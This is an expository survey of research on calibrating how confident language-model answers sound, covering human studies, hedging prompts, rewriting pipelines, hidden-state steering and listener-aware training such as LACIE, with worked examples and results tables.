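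A participant who read the full version had to rate answer A after the model had apparently switched to D, so a low rating would reflect the contradiction as much as the modest tone. The other versions also contain mistakes. The short, high-confidence one includes the claim that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is true of momentum but not of velocity. The long, low-confidence one suggests that the carts might move in different directions, although they are stuck together, before giving A as the answer.

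The low-confidence prompt makes such problems likely because it tells the model to write about why it is not sure. A model with good grounds for its answer then has to invent doubts. When the answer is wrong, the request might bring out a real objection that readers can use, so some of the gain from matching may come from the arguments in the text. A single example can't show how often any of this happened.

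A supplementary experiment with 81 more people avoided much of the problem. The researchers gave the model its own default explanation and asked it to rewrite the text as if it were not sure, somewhat sure or very sure. In the cart example, the rewritten versions keep answer A and nearly all of the reasoning. The low-confidence version adds "I am not entirely sure, but I believe", and the medium one adds "based on my understanding". The researchers didn't vary length in this experiment, and they again used tuned thresholds to select the matching ratings afterwards.

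| Model | ECE, matched by rewriting | Calibration gap closed | AUC, matched by rewriting | Discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 | 66% | 0.678 | 55% |
| PaLM2 | 0.195 | 70% | 0.689 | 60% |

The gains are slightly smaller than in the second experiment for GPT-3.5 and clearly larger for PaLM2, so altered answers or invented doubts probably did not cause most of the original effect. The rewriting prompts still called for phrases expressing confidence or uncertainty, so these results are also evidence about explicit statements, though less formulaic ones.

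Both methods need extra runs of the model. Steyvers and colleagues list having to prompt it twice as a limitation of their approach. In trivia, P(true) takes a further run, and rewriting needs a default explanation to start from. Steyvers and colleagues leave generating an explanation that matches the model's confidence in a single step to future research.

### Why people's own answers did not improve

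On multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the explanation. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% of the time with PaLM2, which was right 47% of the time. They agreed with the model in 82% of all cases. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Selecting the matched explanations improved participants' calibration and discrimination but did not raise their accuracy.

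We should expect this from readers who know nothing about the subject. Suppose the model chooses among four options and gives its preferred one a probability of p, and that its probabilities are roughly accurate. The other three then have an average chance of (1 − p)/3 of being correct. Because the preferred option has the highest probability, p is at least 0.25, so the others average at most 0.25. Even when the model is very unsure, these readers do no better by switching to another option at random.

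A forced choice between four options therefore cannot show most of the benefit matching could offer. Someone who recognises a doubtful answer can look it up, ask an expert or put off a decision, but the participants could do none of these. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy displayed a model's confidence as a number. People relied on the model more when the number was high, but their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

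### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the matching experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, though several newer studies repeat parts of it. There also seems to have been no live test in which a system chose the style of each answer as it replied to a user.

People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when they read a reasoning model's default explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers. Because these numbers are equal, the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgments equals their AUC, so the results can be compared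 with those of Steyvers and colleagues.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The accuracies correspond to AUCs between 0.54 and 0.60, no better than with the older models' default explanations. The conditions differ in how the answer is explained, and none includes a deliberate statement of confidence. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy was just as high with the full reasoning trace, but that was because people accepted more of the right answers, while the arguments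 for and against also led them to reject more of the wrong ones. With 25 people and about 200 judgments in each condition, a difference of six points could easily be chance.

*Seeing the reasoning* (2026) also found an effect of stated confidence. In an online study, 68 people checked facts with the help of a model's displayed reasoning. The study varied whether the reasoning was correct and whether it was framed as certain, uncertain, or neither. Certainty cues increased people's trust and their confidence in their decisions. As with the nine styles, this shows that people respond to explicit statements, but it does not show that they benefit from them.

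Poelitz and colleagues ran the closest test of matching itself, using a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person describes a piece, and the AI picks one and reports what it has done. Only the AI can see the available pieces. In the main part of the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. They could not influence what happened next, so this was not a live test either. But each participant read only one kind of message throughout, so the ratings did not need to be filtered afterwards.

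With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and had an AUC of 0.50. Another group read messages that precisely described the chosen piece and, for moves the researchers knew were wrong, also explicitly expressed uncertainty. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones. The added description accounts for part of the improvement. Message length probably doesn't contribute, because the expressions of uncertainty made the messages only about one word longer on average than descriptions alone.

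These hedges came from people who knew the truth, and participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong moves. The result was worse when the researchers based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty. They asked the model for the probability that each piece was the intended one and hedged the moves where the probabilities were most spread out. The spread detected errors with an AUC of only about 0.55. People followed the hedges but did not make better decisions, and the researchers warn that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good.

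The token probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions would not have worked here with the same thresholds. The probabilities averaged 0.97, although only 53% of the moves were right. With that average, at most 12% of the moves can have a confidence below 0.75, so the rule tuned for GPT-3.5 would have put "I am sure" before at least 88% of them.

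## Adjusting tone by prompting, rewriting and steering

A rule like the one Steyvers and colleagues tested sets how sure an answer should sound, but a separate method is needed to produce that tone. Developers can instruct the model in its prompt, have a second model rewrite the finished answer, or alter the model's hidden states while it writes. All three methods have made tone follow internal confidence more closely, as judged by other language models. They do this mainly by adding hedges, so the results concern explicit statements of uncertainty.

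### Prompting

A plain request to hedge helps only a little. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested four such requests on 16 models and ten sets of questions. It measured how well tone matched internal confidence using cMFG, the faithful calibration score that gives every confidence level equal weight. Without a request, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best prompt for each set of questions raised this to 0.50 to 0.62, and the exact wording made little difference. Even when asked to hedge, GPT-4o mini gave an unhedged two-word answer naming the wrong producer for the film *Yuva*, although its internal confidence was only 0.40.

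The researchers also tried 12 more elaborate prompts on five models, and the best raised the score by up to 0.08. Telling the model to be shy lowered the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because it made all their answers more modest. Another prompt, which allowed filler words such as "uh" and "basically" that are closer to implicit cues, raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. But this prompt also suggested "I guess" and kept the request to hedge, so the fillers may not have caused the improvement.

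MetaFaith tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty, an ability that psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. A "master prompt" first asks GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a set of instructions on this theme. The developer then gives one of them to the answering model as a system prompt, which applies to every question. The instructions come in three versions:

- The first asks the model to reflect on its confidence before it answers.
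- The second describes the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity.
- The third adds a list of 17 hedges with probabilities, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.69 for "probably" and 0.51 for "about even".

With the third version, a model that is about 70% sure of its date should write, "The Tay Bridge probably fell in 1879." The prompt doesn't give the 70% figure, so the model has to judge its own confidence as it writes. The method therefore needs no extra samples and works with closed models.

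The table shows the average cMFG over the ten sets of questions for five of the 14 models tested with the third version.

| Model | No request | Plain request | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The headline gain of "up to 61%" corresponds to Tulu 3 70B, which started lowest. HaluEval, a set of questions about whether a given answer contains a hallucination, also has a large effect on the averages. Gemini's score on it rose from 0 to 0.68. Without HaluEval, Gemini's gain over the plain request falls from 0.12 to 0.06, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.13 to 0.09. Accuracy changed little for most models, though it fell by 0.04 for two of them.

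These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, since a model that always sounded 50% sure could score 0.75. Liu and colleagues report rank correlations between tone and confidence only for the simpler prompts, and these were mostly weak. The gains may not carry over to reasoning models, since none were tested.

The list of hedges may also make the method look better than it is. It assigns 0.129 to "little chance" and 0.224 to "we doubt", and the judge model's instructions include example sentences with these phrases and the same scores. The answering model and the judge therefore share a scale that ordinary readers have never seen. But the values come from a survey of people, and the second version, which has no list, did nearly as well on one set of questions. Removing the talk of metacognition and keeping only the list lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.07, so both parts seem to help.

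Liu and colleagues did ask three graduate students who work with language models to compare answers to 120 questions. For each question, the students saw three answers written with the plain request and three written with MetaFaith, and chose the set that conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully and reliably. They picked the MetaFaith set 83% of the time. But they had to ignore whether the answers were right, so the result doesn't show that MetaFaith helps people judge which answers to trust. Seeing three answers from each prompt also let them notice when the model contradicted itself, which someone who reads a single answer cannot do.

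### Why one number is not enough for tone

A rewriting system needs a target for how sure the new text should sound. Yeh and colleagues use the Beta distribution of readers' confidence, which captures how far readers agree as well as their average. Suppose five readers see each of these phrasings:

| Phrasing | Readers' confidence | Mean | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is about a 70% chance that it fell in 1879" | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.70 | 22.8 | 9.8 |
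| "I believe it fell in 1879" | 0.40, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The parameters follow from the mean m and the sample variance v of the ratings:

$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1,\qquad \alpha=m(\alpha+\beta)$$

The sum is 32.6 for the first phrasing and 3.2 for the second because the readers agree more about the first. A single score of 0.7 would not distinguish the two. But if such answers are right 70% of the time, the readers' average Brier score is 0.215 with the first phrasing and 0.25 with the second. They would also score 0.25 if they all ignored the wording and gave the answer an even chance, so "I believe" does not help these five readers, even though it is perfectly calibrated on average here.

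Yeh and colleagues also use the distribution to measure how much the truth would surprise readers. They add 1 to α if the answer is right, or to β if it is wrong, and compare the updated distribution with the original:

$$\mathrm{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\text{updated}\,\|\,\text{original})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. A lower FD (faithfulness divergence) is meant to be better. But in the example, with answers right 70% of the time, the expected FD is 0.49 for the first phrasing and 0.41 for the second, which is vaguer. The vaguer phrasing scores better because readers who disagree have no firm shared belief for the truth to contradict. A system could therefore improve its FD by writing ambiguously. The researchers advise against using FD as the only target, and ECE and AUC are safer guides to whether rewriting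 works.

### Rewriting towards a target

The retrieval-augmented pipeline changes an answer after the model has written it. In the version that worked best, it has four steps:

1. The system samples 20 answers, groups them by meaning and takes one from the largest group. If that group has 16 answers, the starting distribution has α = 16 and β = 4, with a mean of 0.8.
2. It corrects the mean using a curve fitted to earlier answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. If the curve lowers 0.8 to 0.6, the target becomes α = 12 and β = 8, which keeps the sum at 20.
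3. It searches a prepared list of hedges, each with its own Beta distribution. It shortlists the 30 with the closest means and keeps the five whose distributions are most similar to the target.
4. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites the answer to match the confidence of these hedges, with instructions to preserve the meaning.

The correction in step 2, known as Platt scaling, is

$$\mu'=\sigma(w\cdot\mathrm{logit}(\mu)+b)$$

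where μ is the old mean, μ′ the new one, w and b are fitted values, and logit is the inverse of σ. This step aims the tone at the truth. A model that is right only 60% of the time when 80% of its samples agree should sound 0.6 sure, even though faithful calibration would call for 0.8.

The target's spread is harder to justify. With 20 samples, α + β is always 20, regardless of the question or the reader. The pipeline therefore looks for hedges on which readers agree to a degree set only by the number of samples, and only the target's mean carries useful information about the particular answer.

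Yeh and colleagues tested the pipeline with five open-weight models on MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They fitted the curve on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives averages over the five models, using a version of ECE adapted to distributions.

| Measure and answer | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
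| ECE, original | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| ECE, plain request to hedge | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ECE, rewritten | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| AUC, original | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUC, plain request to hedge | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| AUC, rewritten | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Rewriting roughly halved the calibration error, but discrimination improved less and remained modest. Agreement among samples had an AUC of only about 0.65, so better wording could hardly have improved discrimination much more.

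ECE can be misleading by itself, as another version of the pipeline shows. This version sets the target from how confident the original answer sounds, which contains little information about whether the answer is right. ECE still fell by about 40% on each dataset, but AUC barely changed (0.51 to 0.53, 0.50 to 0.49 and 0.61 to 0.60). The original answers sounded much too confident overall, and this version mostly made them sound less confident.

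The list of hedges seems to help control tone. When the rewriting model received α and β without the list, it preserved the content equally well, but the tone of its answers followed the target much less closely. With the list, the correlation between the target and the tone of the rewritten answers was above 0.9.

Three small language models, rather than people, judged the rewritten answers. The same models had scored the hedges for the list, so some of that high correlation comes from using the same judges twice. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected. But the judges' instructions included average ratings for various phrases from that same collection, so the check is less independent than it looks.

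The judges are also told to give a score near 100 to any sentence that has no hedge or is a short, decisive answer, so the pipeline could not learn from them how to convey doubt without hedging. In principle it could retrieve examples of unhedged styles instead of phrases, but someone would first have to measure how confident those styles sound to people.

### Steering the model's hidden states

Steering changes the wording while the model is writing. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls how uncertain an answer sounds. To find it, they prompted a model to express uncertainty and had Llama 3.1 70B score its answers. They then took the questions with the most and the least uncertain answers, and calculated the average hidden state at the last token of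 each group. In a given layer of the network, the direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

$$r=\frac{\bar h_{\text{uncertain}}-\bar h_{\text{certain}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{uncertain}}-\bar h_{\text{certain}}\rVert}$$

During writing, the system adds a multiple of this direction to each hidden state:

$$h\leftarrow h+s\,r$$

A positive s makes the wording less certain and a negative s makes it more certain. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 5) for uncertain answers and (0, 1) for certain ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). With s = 2, adding s × r to a hidden state of (1, 2) gives (2.2, 3.6).

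Ji and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Increasing the size of s in either direction changed the wording more. A direction calculated from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others, so it is not tied to particular facts. Qwen's wording changed much less than the other models' because its two groups of hidden states are further apart. In the example, s = 2 covers 40% of the distance between the averages, but if the averages were 50 apart, it would cover only 4%. Each model therefore needs its own range of s values.

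To match tone to internal confidence, the researchers used steering to bring expressed uncertainty closer to semantic entropy. The correlation between the two rose from 0.34 to 0.55 for Llama and from 0.28 to 0.60 for Mistral, averaged over the three sets of questions. The researchers emphasise a reduction of about 30% in confident wrong answers. The table shows what happened to all the answers:

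| Share of answers | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |

The zeros appear because the researchers counted every wrong answer given before steering as confident. For both models, about two thirds of the reduction came from refusing more questions and so giving fewer wrong answers. Only about a third came from hedging the wrong answers that remained. The share of right answers also fell by about two percentage points.

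A refusal can be useful, but it withholds the answer, whereas style matching is supposed to leave the answer unchanged. The direction probably mixes refusal with uncertain tone because the judge counts "I don't know" as an extreme form of uncertainty. Excluding refusals from the answers used to calculate the direction might separate them. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, so most developers can't use it on closed models.

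A judge model also measured these gains, so they do not show that readers' trust became more accurate. Ji and colleagues define expressed uncertainty by the probability a listener would assign to the claim, which could in principle include implicit cues. But they found the direction using answers from a prompt that asks for uncertainty, so it mainly controls hedges and refusals. To steer tone without hedges or refusals, one could calculate a direction from unhedged answers that people had rated by how sure they sounded. The emotional and logical directions that Tsujimura and Tagade found are possible starting points, though untested for this purpose.

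## Training a model on how a listener will take its answer

Prompting, rewriting and steering all require someone to decide how sure an answer should sound. Training can instead use an answer's effect on its reader. The model writes replies in many styles, a simulated listener (a second model that stands in for a reader) reacts to them, and training favours the replies that got the right reaction. This can in principle shape any cue that affects the listener's reaction, including tone and detail, but models trained this way also learn to hedge, state percentages and decline to answer, so the results mix implicit cues with explicit statements.

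### How LACIE builds its training data

The main example is LACIE, short for Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built its training data from 10,000 trivia questions in five steps:

1. Mistral 7B, a small open model, writes ten replies to each question. The prompt asks for one or two sentences that reflect how confident the model is and why.
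2. A follow-up prompt extracts the short answer from each reply, and the system checks it against a list of accepted answers.
3. The system masks the short answer in the reply.
4. The listener, which is also Mistral 7B, reads the masked reply and gives a probability of accepting it. Its instructions are to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only the phrasing.
5. The system counts the reply as accepted if this probability is above the median for the training data, which was 0.66.

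The masking matters because without it, the listener accepted most replies when the speaker was the same model. Telling the listener to ignore its own knowledge was not enough.

The listener's prompt contains two worked examples, one in which it accepts a reply that claims to be 100% sure and one in which it rejects a reply that admits to a random guess. Both replies state their confidence explicitly, so the examples don't show the listener how to treat length, detail or a firm tone. Its reaction to those depends on its own training.

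Each reply now has one of four outcomes, which the researchers rank as follows:

$$U(\text{right, accepted})=U(\text{wrong, rejected})>U(\text{right, rejected})>U(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

The ranking places accepting a wrong answer below rejecting a right one. It sets no exact values, but the instructions for a later test with people used scores in the same order: 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. With these scores, if an answer has a chance p of being right, accepting it earns p − (1 − p) on average and rejecting it earns (1 − p) − 0.5p, so accepting is better when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

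### The ranking applied to one question

Suppose these are four of the ten replies about the Tay Bridge:

| | Reply after masking | Year given | Listener's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It fell in [masked], in a storm, with a train on it." | 1879 | 0.85 | Right, accepted |
| B | "I'm only guessing, but maybe [masked]." | 1879 | 0.30 | Right, rejected |
| C | "It was [masked]. I remember it from school." | 1877 | 0.80 | Wrong, accepted |
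| D | "Possibly [masked], but I don't really know." | 1880 | 0.25 | Wrong, rejected |

A and D tie for first place, B comes next and C is last. That gives five types of training pair: A over B, A over C, D over B, D over C, and B over C. The researchers kept 2,757 pairs of each type, for a total of 13,785.

The preference for D over B is odd, because both replies sound unsure and only B has the right year. A fifth of the training pairs therefore favour a wrong answer over a right one. This could have made Mistral less accurate, but its accuracy on the questions it still answered hardly changed (59% before training and 60% after).

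The model's internal confidence enters training through the mix of right and wrong replies it gives to a question, though no step computes it. Suppose the model gives ten replies, and the listener accepts half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. If eight are right, an accepted reply beats a rejected one in 16 pairs and loses in five. If only two are right, it wins in one pair and loses in 20. (These counts are from before the researchers balanced the types of pairs.) Firm replies therefore mostly win on questions the model usually gets right, and tentative ones mostly win on questions it usually gets wrong. To adjust its tone in the same way on new questions, the model has to use whatever internal signs distinguish the two kinds of question.

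### Direct preference optimisation

The pairs then serve as data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method developed by Rafailov and colleagues. DPO makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other one. It minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

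Here x is the question, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the other one. π_θ is the probability the model in training gives a reply, π_ref is the probability the original model gives it, and β controls how far the two may differ. As before, σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference of logarithms is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the difference is log 4. With β = 1, σ(log 4) is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

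### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and the chat version of each. They compared LACIE with training that simply preferred right answers to wrong ones and used no listener. These are the results for the base models on 1,000 new trivia questions, with AUC and ECE calculated from the listener's probability of accepting each reply:

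| Model | AUC before | AUC, right answers preferred | AUC, LACIE | ECE before | ECE, LACIE | Abstained before | Abstained, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 13% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 13% | 33% |

On average, LACIE raised AUC by 20.7 points and lowered ECE by 7.8 points. Its AUC was also 13.3 points higher than after training without a listener, so training on the correctness of answers alone did not produce the full gain.

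However, the trained models often gave no answer, although every training example contained one. Declining to answer isn't style matching, but these abstentions were fairly well placed. The original Mistral had been right on only 33% of the questions where the trained version abstained, compared with 62% of the others.

Abstentions may explain much of the gain in AUC. The researchers left them out of ECE but apparently not out of AUC, where they would count as wrong answers that are easy to reject. For the trained Mistral, they made up about 46% of all wrong replies. If the listener ranked every abstention below every right answer, and still had an AUC of 0.54 on the rest, the total would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.54, or about 0.75, which is as high as the measured value. The same effect could account for the gains of the other two base models.

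The chat models are better evidence that training also changed how the answers sounded. After training, the chat version of Llama 3 8B abstained on only 8% of questions. Those abstentions alone could have raised its AUC from 0.59 to about 0.67 at most, but it reached 0.72. The fall in ECE for the base models also supports this conclusion.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested Mistral on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. Judge models rated 27% of its answers as truthful before training, 39% after the training without a listener and 55% after LACIE. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. Replies such as "I don't know" generally count as uninformative, so an increase in them can explain at most about 9 points of the 28-point gain in truthfulness.

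### Results with people

The researchers tested this on people with 100 trivia questions, half of which the original Mistral had answered correctly. They paired each question with the model's replies from before and after training. Five people played a trivia game in which each reply came from a "teammate", and accepted or rejected it without looking anything up. The researchers dropped the cases where a player already knew the answer.

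| | Original Mistral 7B | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

With yes-or-no decisions, AUC is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It rose from 0.54 to 0.70, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 when they matched its opening statements to its confidence.

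The samples are small. If all the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the fall in how often people accepted wrong answers would be about 15 to 55 percentage points, so some improvement is likely but its size is very uncertain. For right answers, the interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 15. The claim that people accepted right answers as often as before therefore has weaker support than the claim that they accepted fewer wrong ones. Only five people made the judgments, so one person's habits could affect many of them. The test also covered only one 7-billion-parameter model.

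Abstentions complicate this test too, because people can reject a reply that gives no answer without paying attention to its tone. On the larger question set, a quarter of the trained model's replies gave no answer. If the share was similar here, about 20 of the 78 replies gave no answer, which could account for most of the 24 that people rightly rejected.

### Which cues changed?

To see what the model had learned, the researchers sorted 100 replies by the cues they contained, without knowing which version of the model had written each one. The trained model hedged and abstained more when it was wrong, and added more detail and gave fewer bare answers when it was right. It also stated its confidence explicitly more often, whether high or low.

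The trained model often combined a firm tone with such statements of confidence. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December", put its confidence at 100%, and gave as its reason, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The reply is assertive, but a reader could have judged how sure to be from the number alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that the confident replies often stress how easy a question is, which users may find annoying or off-putting.

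LACIE is weak evidence that implicit cues work by themselves, because it did not test hedges, abstentions, detail and tone separately. Any one of them could have produced most of the improvement. LACIE already removes the answer from each reply before the listener sees it. Removing hedges and confidence numbers at the same step could test the implicit cues alone, since the listener could reward only the cues that remain.

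Invented details would still be a problem, because LACIE checks only the short answer. A reply that gives the right year but invents a cause for the collapse counts as right, and training favours the invention if it makes the listener more likely to accept the answer. The original models already made up backstories, such as having seen a film in the cinema.

### Rewarding a reader's forecast

LACIE's listener only accepts or rejects, so its ranking makes no distinction between a reply that sounds 70% sure and one that sounds 95% sure, as long as the listener accepts both. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, use a finer reward for paragraphs that may contain many claims. Their model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader then uses it to answer a related question with a probability for each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm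 of the probability given to the true answer:

$$R=\log f(x,z)_y$$

Here z is the paragraph, x the question, y the true answer and f the reader's forecast. Suppose a paragraph leaves the reader to choose between 1879 and 1877, and on such questions the first choice is right 70% of the time. If the reader gives it a probability q, the expected reward is

$$0.7\log q+0.3\log(1-q)$$

This is −0.93 when q is 0.95, −0.69 when q is 0.5, and reaches its maximum of −0.61 when q is 0.7. The model therefore scores highest when its paragraph leads the reader to the true frequency. A scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*.

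The training has two stages. First, Llama 2 7B learns to write paragraphs that contain statements of confidence. The examples come from Claude 2, which merges eight draft paragraphs into one and bases the confidence in each claim on how many drafts contain it. Second, reinforcement learning raises the probability of paragraphs that receive a high reward. To save computation, two small models stand in for the reader. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability.

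Band and colleagues tested the result with Claude 2 as a simulated reader and with people, who judged paragraphs for 1,008 trivia questions. The researchers told both to rely on the text, not their own knowledge.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | ECE, simulated reader | ECE, people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for factual accuracy | 0.367 | 0.404 |
| After the first stage | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| After both stages | 0.108 | 0.116 |

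All three versions were right about 60% of the time in the test with people. The first expressed almost no doubt, so readers took its answers as certain and were overconfident by about 40 points. Expressing more doubt in every answer could have removed most of that error, but the trained model instead varied its confidence widely. Its confidence stayed close to the actual success rate at most levels, so it must also have helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The step from 0.163 to 0.116 is the fairest test of the reader's reward, and it is much smaller than the first step.

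The gains carried over partly to other subjects. On biomedical questions, ECE with the simulated reader was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the version trained for accuracy. In biographies, which the model had not been trained to write, ECE was 0.27 when scored claim by claim, compared with 0.60. Part of the accuracy in the biographies came from vaguer claims.

These results are almost entirely about explicit statements of confidence. A typical biography contains phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", and Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the statements are fairly unambiguous. The reward would allow implicit cues, but it depends on the reader arriving at the right probability, which is easiest to convey as a percentage. The first stage of training also taught the model to write this way, and the second penalised it for moving too far from that starting point.

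### Training without a listener

A model can also learn to hedge explicitly without a simulated reader. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) draws ten answers to each question and measures the model's internal confidence in each one by the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. A table converts this share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "quite likely" for 0.70 to 0.80. Another model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model then learns to imitate the result. The training does not require knowing which answers are right, and it does not reward the model for persuading or informing a reader.

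The training aims for faithful calibration, which means that the model's wording matches its confidence. On the PopQA trivia questions, training raised OLMo 2 13B's cMFG, a measure of faithful calibration introduced by Yona and colleagues, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

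Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and did not test whether the hedges helped readers. GPT-5 scored the phrases on the same scale used to produce the training data. When they trained a model with a different set of phrases, they changed the judge's examples to match. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the scale, but not whether readers interpret the phrases the same way.

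Readers might well misunderstand some of the phrases. About 54% of the trained model's answers on PopQA used "impossible" or "almost impossible", because many of its samples disagreed. One reply names a director and describes him as unlikely to have made the film. This reads as a denial, whereas a tentative answer would still present him as the best guess. The accuracy check would not distinguish the two, because it only tests whether the correct name appears in the reply.

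Other recent methods train a model to state its confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers methods that train a model to imitate suitable confidence scores and methods that reward it when its stated confidence fits the outcome. Rewards can only reinforce confidence levels that the model already produces, so the paper adds an imitation stage first to make the model use a wider range of levels. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reward methods tested, and did not reduce accuracy. Such rewards don't require a listener, because the system can compare the number directly with the outcome. Tone and length have no such fixed meaning, so training them requires some model of how people read.

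### How well simulated listeners stand in for people

The tests with people seem to support the simulated listeners, but both research teams selected participants who read much as the simulated listeners did. To join the LACIE test, people had to give the expected response to four sample replies, two clearly confident and two clearly unsure. This checked that they understood the task, but it also excluded anyone who distrusts a confident stranger. Band and colleagues chose 15 of 117 people through two rounds of tests with unambiguous examples. The team later removed five of the 15, along with their ratings, because those five agreed too little with Claude.

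For the paragraphs from Band and colleagues' final model, people's confidence still correlated less with Claude's (0.63) than with other people's (0.89). The text consisted largely of percentages and clear phrases, and the instructions were to take it literally, so agreement would probably be lower for tone or detail, which don't give a number.

The LACIE listener was stricter than people. After training, the share of Mistral's right answers that the listener accepted fell from 76% to 55%, while the share that people accepted fell only from 84% to 81%. The questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. This difference happened to favour the method, but an error in the other direction would lead people to trust wrong answers that the listener rejected. LACIE also used the same listener for training and testing, so some of the improvement in the simulated results may be specific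 to that model. Testing with a different listener would be an easy way to check.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains a model to describe a picture so that a listener can pick it out, with a reward for success and a penalty for each word. The training had similar effects with simulated and human listeners. Training with only the word penalty made the descriptions short but unsuccessful, which suggests that a reward for brevity needs to be tied to what the listener understands.

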